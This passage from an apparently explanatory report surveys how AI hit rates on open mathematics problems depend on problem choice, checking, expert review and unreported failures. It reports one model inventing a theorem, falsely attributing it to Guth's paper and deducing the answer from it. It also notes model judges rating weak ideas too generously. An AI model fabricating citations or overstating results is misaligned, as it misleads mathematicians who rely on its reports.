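| Round | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
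| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 | |

A new instance of the model that had produced each answer then reviewed it. About 105 of the 125 answers (84%) passed, which is just over half the full sample. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating this as a rate of newly solved problems. A model may miss errors in its own kind of work, and no expert checked the answers.

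Many of the counterexamples were also very simple. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. One number theory conjecture failed for the trivial group, which contains only the identity element. Suppose, for example, that someone conjectures that every finite group of a certain kind contains a non-identity element with some special property. The trivial group has no non-identity elements, so if it counts as a group of that kind, it refutes the claim. The author almost certainly meant to exclude it and would need to add only the word "nontrivial".

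Other counterexamples included a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The models' instructions had told them to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, but the reviewing models judged that a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two rounds relied on a mistake or a missing assumption in the statement. This is partly because authors often state their assumptions elsewhere in a paper, or leave them out because specialists take them for granted.

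A simple counterexample can also be a real refutation. Jenne and colleagues point out that sometimes nobody has tried to solve a conjecture that appears in a paper. A ring of five points may then be enough to disprove a claim its author really believed. The results fit this explanation. Counterexamples made up 60% of the answers in the first round but only 35% in the third, when the easy ones were gone, and the reviewing models classed five of the last six as nontrivial modifications of known examples. In OpenAI's October release, counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems, many of which people had probably worked on for years.

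Papers published after the conjectures were posed had already settled nine of the ones that the models proved, although for three of these the model gave an independent argument. Some other proofs followed almost immediately from published results.

The models also introduced few new definitions. Of the 125 proposed answers, 100 contained none beyond those in the source paper or the standard literature. Mathematicians often make progress by defining a new object that makes a problem easier to think about, as Thurston and Hamilton did in their work on the Poincaré conjecture. But a good proof of a narrow conjecture may not need a new definition, so this count is only rough evidence, and Jenne and colleagues treat new definitions as just one possible sign of novelty.

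Failed attempts that were longer or had more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. A typical failed attempt contained between five and eight statements with proofs and seemed close to a solution. Gowers had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Pro, whose replies repeatedly included claims to have narrowed down his question. Still, seven of the 11 proofs in the third round built on the earlier attempts, so some of the progress was real.

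### Same conjectures, different models and budgets

Keeping the problems the same makes it easier to see how the model and the budget affect a hit rate. Researchers have done this with conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed many of the OEIS conjectures. One of his conjectures is that every natural number is a sum of four squares, x² + y² + z² + w², in which x + 3y + 5z is also a square. For the number 3, x = y = w = 1 and z = 0 work, because x + 3y + 5z is then 4. Other people have since proved this conjecture.

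A team at Google DeepMind asked its Gemini model to select 500 of the database's 2,649 open conjectures that were non-trivial, interesting and suitable for automatic proof, but not famous. An AI agent then translated them into Lean, and the team excluded eight for technical reasons. In May 2026 the team's system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. It also settled 9 of 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, or about 2.5%.

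AlphaProof Nexus maintains a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps missing. Some agents revise the sketches, a specialised program tries to fill in individual steps, and other agents rank the sketches by how plausible, clear and novel they are. The rankings influence which sketches the system develops next.

In August, Adamczewski gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models in a much simpler set-up, with little more than a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported the remaining budget. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and could spend up to $50. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. The total cost per settled conjecture was similar to AlphaProof Nexus's. This doesn't prove that a simple design is better, because AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out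 two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

A model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and separate software confirmed that the proof was of exactly the given statement and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The model worked in one isolated environment, and compiling and checking took place in two others, so it couldn't tamper with the checker. When Adamczewski ran a second checker on Opus 4.8's proofs, the model's total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because five of the Lean statements had an unusual defect.

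With a budget of $200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44% of a random subset of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43%. The rate generally rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Quadrupling the budget should therefore add about six points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by about that much, from 22% on the full set to 29% on the subset. Adamczewski saw no sign that the gains were levelling off at $200, so the 44% partly reflects the budget limit. Giving the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

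The conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the database entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references, and Sun proposed 37% of them. A conjecture that has been open for ten years may be hard, or nobody may have spent much time on it.

### Problems that experts selected for difficulty

The second batch of First Proof, the test of research-level proof-writing, avoids neglected problems by using ones mathematicians had just solved but not published. Contributors supplied problems that need an unusual idea and have a proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose, so the selection favoured problems that were hard for AI.

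Four systems then had one attempt at all ten problems, with a 24-hour limit. At least two specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a second check.

| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
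|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because a technical fault prevented it from answering one problem, and Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted some of its runs. Together the systems got passing results on seven problems. ProofCouncil and Moonshot run mainly on the same model as the OpenAI entry, with added layers of checking and repeated attempts. ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as the OpenAI entry and got a passing result on one more problem.

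The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on a problem about lattices and related questions, and two of the three systems that answered it produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken about two weeks of part-time work, but no system solved it. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's papers and deduced the answer from it.

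The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three solved Richard Schwartz's problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting Schwartz's proof of an earlier result, mostly without proper credit. But ProofCouncil also found a new way to prove a result about a randomly perturbed equation, which impressed the referees. Persistence also helped. In one case, Abouzaid told Scientific American (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*), a system carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

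An incomplete answer could pass. One problem asked for every probability p for which an inequality holds. The contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, though it may hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for two families of fractions, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and finding counterexamples for almost all values above 1/3.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection run by the research group Epoch AI, contains problems that nobody had solved. Its purpose, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, is to provide a "denominator" for AI results, since an impressive solution doesn't show how many comparable problems the same system would fail. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and three editors assigned each one to a tier:

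- **Moderately interesting:** at least two independent teams have worked on a problem that is at least ten years old, but it isn't a priority for any large research programme.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this.
- **Major advance:** a typical mathematician in the wider field, such as number theory, would take notice.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would want to know.

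These tiers are expert opinions, and one of the editors, Thomas Bloom, comments that mathematical tastes differ widely, even among the editors.

Every problem also needs a program that can verify a solution, which favours questions that ask for a specific object or algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would probably score well below 100%. It gives each model four attempts per problem and removes a problem once it is settled, so it doesn't publish percentage scores.

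Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the same problem at least some of the time. The problem was in the lowest tier. According to the blogger extrasmall0 in *Moderately Interesting*, the collection had 15 problems at that point, 11 of them in the higher tiers. The count of one solution predates the major results of the summer and autumn, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

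A newer test by the same group, *FrontierMath Erdős*, does give percentages. Bloom looked for especially interesting and difficult problems among 652 that Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026, and chose 68. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra settled two problems (3%), and four other models settled none.

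### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The results on *FrontierMath Erdős* and OEIS Open show how much the choice of problems matters. Both tests require a Lean proof or disproof, and the Erdős test allows a larger budget. The best score on the Erdős problems was 3%, by GPT-6 Astra, and the best on the OEIS subset was 44%, by Claude Fable 5, an older model. Bloom selected the Erdős problems for interest and difficulty, while Gemini was told to leave out famous problems and choose OEIS problems that looked suitable for automatic proof. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is much worse at mathematics than Claude Fable 5.

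| Test | Who chose the problems | Attempted | Spending per problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, by a method it didn't explain | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per successful result | Lean for some papers | 372 solved or advanced (9%) |
| OpenConjecture | Random draw from recent papers | 200 | About $1 to $3 | Review by the same model | About 105 approved (53%) |
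| AlphaProof Nexus on OEIS | Gemini, from people's conjectures | 492 | Up to about $50 for solved ones | Lean | 44 (9%) |
| OEIS Open, full set | Same conjectures | 492 | Up to $50 | Lean | 147 (30%) |
| OEIS Open, subset | Random draw from the full set | 100 | Up to $200 | Lean | 44 (44%) |
| First Proof, second batch | Mathematicians, after other models had failed | 10 | About $12 to $480 on average | Expert referees | 1 to 6, depending on the system |
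| *FrontierMath Erdős* | Thomas Bloom | 68 | Up to $300 | Lean | 2 (3%) |

OpenAI's release and AlphaProof Nexus's work on the OEIS both have a rate of 9%, but OpenAI's rate includes partial progress on problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, while AlphaProof Nexus's includes only complete Lean proofs and disproofs of mostly obscure conjectures. OpenConjecture has the highest rate among the tests that used unsolved problems, but its answers were checked only by the model that wrote them. If experts reviewed the answers and rejected those that exploited a missing assumption, the rate would fall by an unknown amount.

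A single test can produce very different success rates, depending on what is counted. In First Proof's second batch, 17 of the 39 submitted solutions (44%) passed. The best system passed on 60% of the problems and the worst on 10%, but 70% of the problems had a passing solution from at least one system. A company that ran many systems and announced only their successes could report the 70% without mentioning the 22 solutions that failed.

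Comparisons are more reliable when the problems, budget and check stay the same. For example, the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the full OEIS set suggests that Opus 4.8 was the better prover in that set-up.

### Choosing the problem

None of these rates measures strategic taste, because every system received its problems from someone else. A model gets the same credit on OEIS Open for settling a deep conjecture as a dull one. FrontierMath's tiers do reflect how significant the editors judged each problem to be, but a model can solve a "breakthrough" problem without recognising it as one.

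Gemini's selection of 500 conjectures from 2,649 comes closer to a choice of problems. Adamczewski says the available data are not a reliable measure of how much interest the selected conjectures have attracted, so there is no good test of whether Gemini chose well. Gemini also had to look for conjectures that seemed provable, which a model can do without any sense of what is important.

OpenConjecture offers a small test of whether a model can judge which problems are within reach. Before the attempts, a model scored each conjecture on how likely it was to be solved in the near future. Conjectures that the solvers later proved had an average score of 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of scores overlapped a great deal, so the score would be a weak guide to which problems to attempt. Choosing problems only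 by their chance of success would also favour conjectures that are easy to refute, such as one that fails for the trivial group.

In June 2026, First Proof's organisers had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

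## How checking and expert review change the measured yield

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent on all 700 problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com. The agent's hit rate was as high as 31.5% or as low as 0.6%, depending on which results count as successes and which attempts count toward the total. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many responses remained after each filter, which makes the effect of filtering unusually easy to see.

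### One experiment, many success rates

The agent, Aletheia, uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier checks them. The verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, mostly working outside their own specialities, then graded these and narrowed them to 27 candidates for domain experts to examine. The final tally also covers responses that were not among the 27.

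The team couldn't reach a clear verdict on 12 responses, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 interpreted the problem in a way Erdős hadn't intended, which often made it trivial. For five of the remaining 13, Aletheia had found a published solution. For another four, it produced a solution, but someone else turned out to have found it already. The last four appear to be new.

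| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded responses | Share of 63 technically correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 100% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The 6.5% is the useful figure for deciding whether to read a response that the verifier has passed, while the 0.6% is how often the agent solved an open problem. In five of the 13 cases behind the 1.9%, Aletheia mostly cited someone else's proof, so that figure is not a rate of successful proofs.

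The number of new solutions also fell as people looked into them, from a high of nine to five when the paper appeared. About a week later, Wouter van Doorn noticed that one of the five used the same construction as van Doorn's own November comment on the page for a different Erdős problem, which reduced the count to four. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives five, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives four.

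### Proof assistants and the wrong statement

A proof assistant would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs. The checker used for *FrontierMath Erdős* also rejects any submission that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

But the checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people care about. *Formal Conjectures* reports fixing 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. In most of them, the original wording was accurate but the Lean translation wasn't. In other cases, the original omitted a condition that specialists take for granted, or was itself wrong.

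Erdős problem 978 lacked such conditions. It asks whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are free of (k − 2)-th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. For degree 5, the values must be free of cubes. But if 8 = 2³ divides every value of the polynomial, no value is free of cubes and the answer is trivially no. People noticed the gap when they tried to write the problem in Lean, and the revised version rules out such polynomials.

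Boris Alexeev used an AI prover called Aristotle to prove the Lean version of Problem 124, which contained an unintended assumption. Aristotle's proof didn't use that assumption. But the original problem was also flawed, as Feng and colleagues note, and as written it followed trivially from published work.

Misstated problems are likely to be easier than correctly stated ones, as Adamczewski points out, so they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the whole collection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems are misstated, and a system solves 80% of those and 4% of the rest. It will solve 40 misstated problems and 38 correctly stated ones, so more than half of the solved problems will be misstated, compared with 5% of the collection. Google's experience with *Formal Conjectures* fits this. Its provers regularly attempt the whole collection, and when people inspect the results, they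 mostly find misstatements.

The wording also affects how many problems a system is credited with solving. AlphaProof Nexus settled nine Lean statements about Erdős problems, but *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that these cover only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and variants. Only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. For another, the result depends on the definition of "density". The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and the claim is still open under a third.

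A formal translation of a problem can look faithful but miss what makes the problem hard. Vaught's conjecture, in logic, is that certain theories have either countably many countable models (structures that satisfy the theory) or as many as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove, is that no size lies between those two. A formal version that mentions only the sizes follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, excluded Vaught's conjecture for this reason.

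The best protection against misstatements is to have an expert approve each statement before anyone attempts a proof, as Bloom did for the statements that Epoch AI translated for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Reviewing the solved statements afterwards also works. People checked all 44 OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus settled and found none misstated.

### Model reviewers and shared errors

A model reviewer can check arguments that nobody has translated into Lean, but it makes mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on how rare good claims are. Let π be the share of claims that are good, s the chance that a good claim passes the review, and f the chance that a bad one does. Then the share of passed claims that are good is

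πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, 50 of which are good, and a reviewer passes 45 of the good ones (90%). If the reviewer also passes 10% of the 950 bad claims, 95 of those get through. Only 45 of the 140 passed claims (32%) are then good, even though the reviewer is right about 90% of both kinds of claim. If the reviewer passes only 1% of the bad claims, about ten get through, and the share of good claims rises to 83%.

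A second review helps if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer is as accurate as the first but errs independently. It will pass about 40 of the 45 good claims and about ten of the 95 bad ones, so 81% of the remaining claims will be good. But if it misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 95 bad claims will pass again. The share of good claims will then fall from 32% to 30%, because the second reviewer also rejects a few good ones.

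Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, since they learned from the same text and may share misconceptions. They can also lack the same information. Feng and colleagues hadn't given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, and it often chose a different, equally valid meaning of a technical term. A verifier without those definitions would have had no basis for rejecting such an answer. The same concern applies to the self-reviewed answers in OpenConjecture.

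The published counts imply that Aletheia's verifier passed at least 22% of the flawed responses. It passed 137 flawed responses and did not pass 488 of the 700 it checked. If all 488 were flawed, there were 625 flawed responses in total, and the 137 make up 22% of them. If some of the 488 were correct, the share is larger. The verifier still made grading manageable for a small team by raising the share of technically correct responses, at best from about 9% to 31.5%. Newer verifiers may do much better, but measuring them requires someone to grade the responses they pass.

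### Literature searches and results people already had

A valid proof that answers the right question may still be old. On Bloom's site, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke showed how many solutions such searches had missed. As they report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the model helped them find published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't list as solved, along with partial progress on ten others. By February 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column, mostly by searching the literature, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

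One of Aletheia's rediscoveries, problem 397, concerns the central binomial coefficients. The n-th one is the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n, so the sequence starts 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases where two products of these coefficients are equal, with no coefficient used twice. Aletheia gave a formula that produces infinitely many. For example, the 3rd, 4th and 50th coefficients have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th. Dividing both products by the 49th coefficient confirms this, because the 50th is 3.96 times the 49th, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both equal 5,544.

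GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together later found the same answer. Somebody then noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, one that a forum commenter had called "too easy".

Other existing solutions were harder to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowledge of Erdős's question, settles problem 1089. The answer to problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős had proved with Donald Newman before posing the problem. Soon after *First Proof* released its first ten questions, somebody found a partial proof for Martin Hairer's question on an archived copy of his website.

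Feng and colleagues found it harder to check whether a solution was new than to check whether its proof was correct. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems are often already in the literature because many are too simple to have attracted attention when a person first found them. Since a literature search can't prove that a solution is new, they treat their count of new solutions as an upper limit.

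Even a known result can have a new proof. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Terence Tao called the model's solution to problem 281 perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving an open problem. People later found that the result was already in the literature, though Tao thought the proof was rather different from earlier ones.

It is also hard to tell whether a model worked out a known solution or remembered it. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the solutions they classed as rediscoveries. But the logs can't show whether it reproduced something it absorbed during training, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". They think this is very likely for problem 1089, because the 1981 paper's sequel appears repeatedly in the logs. Van Doorn's comment is a better case for genuine rediscovery,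 because it appeared after the base model's training data ended and the logs show no visit to the page.

### Experts, intent and significance

Experts can notice that a correct answer does not address the intended question. Problem 654 asks about n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and whether at least one of the points must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on each axis, in pairs symmetric about the centre. The two points of a pair are equally far from any point on the other axis, so every point has fewer than three-quarters of n different distances. This answers the question as stated on Bloom's site, but in other papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's example puts half of them on one line. The team counted the example as a partial solution, and left out Aletheia's attempt at the stricter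 version because it was wrong.

The mistake in problem 75 was Erdős's own. The problem asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, and in which every finite piece contains a large set of points with no two joined. Erdős left out a limit on the network's total number of points in one of the papers where he stated the problem, and Bloom's site copied that version accurately. Aletheia solved that version correctly using a published theorem. The team realised that it wasn't the intended problem only after consulting outside experts.

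The yield falls further if solutions must also be significant. The team's experts thought that none of the five solutions they first counted as new would make a research paper, and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. They considered only the solution to problem 1051 to be of somewhat broader interest. Aletheia proved there that if an increasing sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grows fast enough, the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational. Counting only this solution as a success gives a hit rate of one in 700, or 0.14%.

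The result's later history supports the experts' view. Aletheia and a group of mathematicians extended it into a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating long proofs, reports a Lean version of that paper. The Lean version confirms that the argument is valid, but the generalisation made the work interesting.

Experts can also judge a problem's significance before AI systems attempt it. Bloom chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* so that a human solution to any of them would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The solutions behind its 3% yield are therefore more likely to be significant than those behind the 1.9% in the Gemini study, though Bloom and Adamczewski warn that a few of the problems may have surprisingly simple solutions.

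Expert time is the scarcest resource in this process. Lauren Williams, one of the creators of *First Proof*, told Scientific American that a model will produce a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it, so the organisers have to check every submission. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that Bloom's site already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. In several cases, even the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them.

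Tao thinks automatic filters could save experts' time by flagging missing citations or poor exposition, but that passing them is no substitute for acceptance by other mathematicians. A result still has to be understood, used in other people's work and eventually included in textbooks. No published hit rate measures this kind of acceptance, partly because doing so would take years.

### Repeated attempts and unreported failures

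If each independent attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Announcing only the successes makes an unreliable system look reliable, whether one person tries 50 times or 50 people each try once.

Repeated attempts also give wrong proofs more chances to pass. Suppose a system writes 50 proofs for a problem and all of them are wrong. A reviewer that passes 10% of wrong proofs, independently each time, has a 99.5% chance of passing at least one. A reviewer that passes 1% has a 39% chance. Making many attempts is therefore much safer with a proof assistant than with a model reviewer.

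In the official run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt per problem and solved two of the 68. Further attempts by Epoch AI, some with larger budgets, raised the total to five, or 7%. The official count also depended on a $300 cost limit. The model disproved Erdős's problem 1 in that run, but the attempt cost $405, so it didn't count.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
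|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | |

Across these 61 problems, 14 of 192 attempts (7%) succeeded. The successes fell on only five problems, two of which the model solved every time. If every problem had been equally hard, the successes would probably have been spread over about a dozen. The formula with a single success rate therefore poorly describes repeated attempts at a whole collection of problems. More attempts help mainly with problems at the edge of a system's ability. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

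Outsiders seldom see figures like these. In a Mastodon post in January, Tao (2026) called the failure to report negative results one of the largest biases in estimates of AI success rates. People whose tools make no progress on an open problem have little reason to say so, and reports of failure are less likely to spread. He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier problems. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady stream of announcements. The estimate predates the models that settled famous problems later in the year.

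Tao was praising a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had built to record failures as well as successes. According to a disclaimer on its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution. Counting the problems labelled "solved" would therefore measure how often models claim solutions, not how often those solutions are correct.

Tao also started a wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Its entries don't give a success rate, because they aren't a set of comparable trials. *From Solvers to Research* describes the wiki as a register of varied activity, and counts its rows separately from the distinct problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao lists what is often missing from public evidence about AI and mathematics: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used, and how much of the solution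 was already in the literature.

### Good work that filters discard

Filters can also lower the yield by rejecting good claims, which is harder to notice because usually nobody examines the rejects. *LeanSide* (2026) measured this for a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts judged 56 of 137 proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it rejected 27% of the correct proofs.

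Such losses are hard to notice from the accepted claims alone, because they barely change the share that are good. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose a reviewer passes 1% of the bad claims but only 73% of the good ones, as LeanSide did. The number of good claims that pass falls from 45 to about 37, but their share of all accepted claims falls only from 83% to 79%.

Requiring a Lean proof lowers the measured yield in areas that Mathlib covers poorly. A correct argument may depend on a standard theorem that nobody has formalised in Lean. The system then has to prove that theorem in Lean too, which can take more work than the new argument. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that its scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as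 a final answer on the conjecture. Custom checking programs have similar faults. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because the programs that checked them might have missed correct solutions.

A reviewer who judges ideas by how promising they look may reject unfamiliar approaches. People working on Erdős problem 1196 had started by rephrasing it in terms of probability. Nature reports that an OpenAI model instead solved it in its original terms, and Tao said that the proof implicitly linked numbers and probability. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the preceding months. A reviewer who ranked unfinished attempts by their resemblance to earlier work might well have dropped this one. The completed proof could be checked formally, and *LeanMarathon* includes such a check.

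Experts also disagree, so the yield depends on how an organiser combines their verdicts. Suppose each of two referees independently accepts 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If both must approve, 64% of the good papers and 1% of the bad ones pass. If one approval is enough, 96% and 19% pass. A journal may prefer to require both approvals, while someone looking for overlooked ideas may prefer to require only one.

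Feng and colleagues made a similar trade-off in the Gemini study. They had non-specialists do the first screening quickly, and accepted that this might make the judgments noisier. Finding out how many good solutions such filters lose would require grading a random sample of the rejects. The mathematicians graded the responses that Aletheia's verifier had passed, so the published counts don't show how many of the other 488 were correct.

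## How well models judge research proposals before the results are in

A reviewer can check a finished proof, but can't confirm that a research proposal was a good one until somebody does the work. To test whether models can pick good proposals, researchers have compared their choices with expert judgments, later citations and the results of the research itself. A model that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another.

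### What each yardstick misses

Experts can rate a proposal as soon as it is written, but they often disagree, and they can be wrong even when they agree. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which agreement between reviewers was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

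Citations exist for millions of papers and don't require a panel of experts. But they take years to build up and depend partly on the author's reputation, the journal and how many people work on the topic. A good proposal that nobody pursued has no citations.

Someone choosing between two experiments most wants to know how they will turn out, but running them is expensive. The outcome also depends on who does the work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully carried out 84% of its own ideas for a reinforcement-learning task, while GPT-5 succeeded with 42% of the same ideas. A method can also raise a test score without being of much interest to anyone.

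### Experts' ratings and model judges

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) is one of the largest expert studies. Its system, SciMuse, used GPT-4 to write ideas for joint projects between pairs of researchers at Germany's Max Planck Society. One researcher from each pair rated how interesting the idea was from 1 to 5. In all, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 ideas. The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

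For some ideas, SciMuse gave GPT-4 a pair of scientific concepts that another program expected to lead to highly cited work. These ideas had an average interest rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas based on random pairs. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but if predicted citations identified interesting ideas, the first group should have scored higher. Ideas based on heavily cited concepts also tended to have higher predicted impact and lower ratings.

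Gu and Krenn then tested whether models could predict which ideas would get a 4 or 5. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.67 and the older GPT-3.5 reached 0.60, so both did better than chance but were far from reliable. Of the five ideas GPT-4o ranked highest, about 46% had received a high rating, compared with about 24% of all the ideas it ranked.

Better models don't seem to have made the ideas much more interesting. In a small comparison added later, six group leaders rated GPT-5.2's ideas 2.58 on average and GPT-4's 2.50. Ideas by PhD students, who had ten minutes for each and no internet access, averaged 2.47. These differences are not statistically significant.

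Model judges also tend to be too generous. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that experts rate weak ideas harshly, while models rate almost everything as acceptable. Models did better when they compared two ideas, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Some model judges also overrate the novelty of model-written ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions from recent papers with model-written ones. Model judges preferred the models' questions, while experts in the field preferred those from the papers. Many of the models' questions were narrow or closely tied to the source paper, and the model judges often missed this unless asked about it.

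A model's ordinary answers can also err in the opposite direction, making a new question sound already studied. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) used 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Someone who asked it about a new idea could easily conclude that other people had already done part of the work. Building each answer from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised the share of answers that plainly called the question unstudied to 95%.

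The closest agreement with experts comes from *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 ideas on qualities such as importance and soundness. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. The sample is small, and GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas. The correlation also wouldn't show whether the model scored too generously, because adding two points to every score would leave it unchanged.

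### TASTE and the cases on which experts agree

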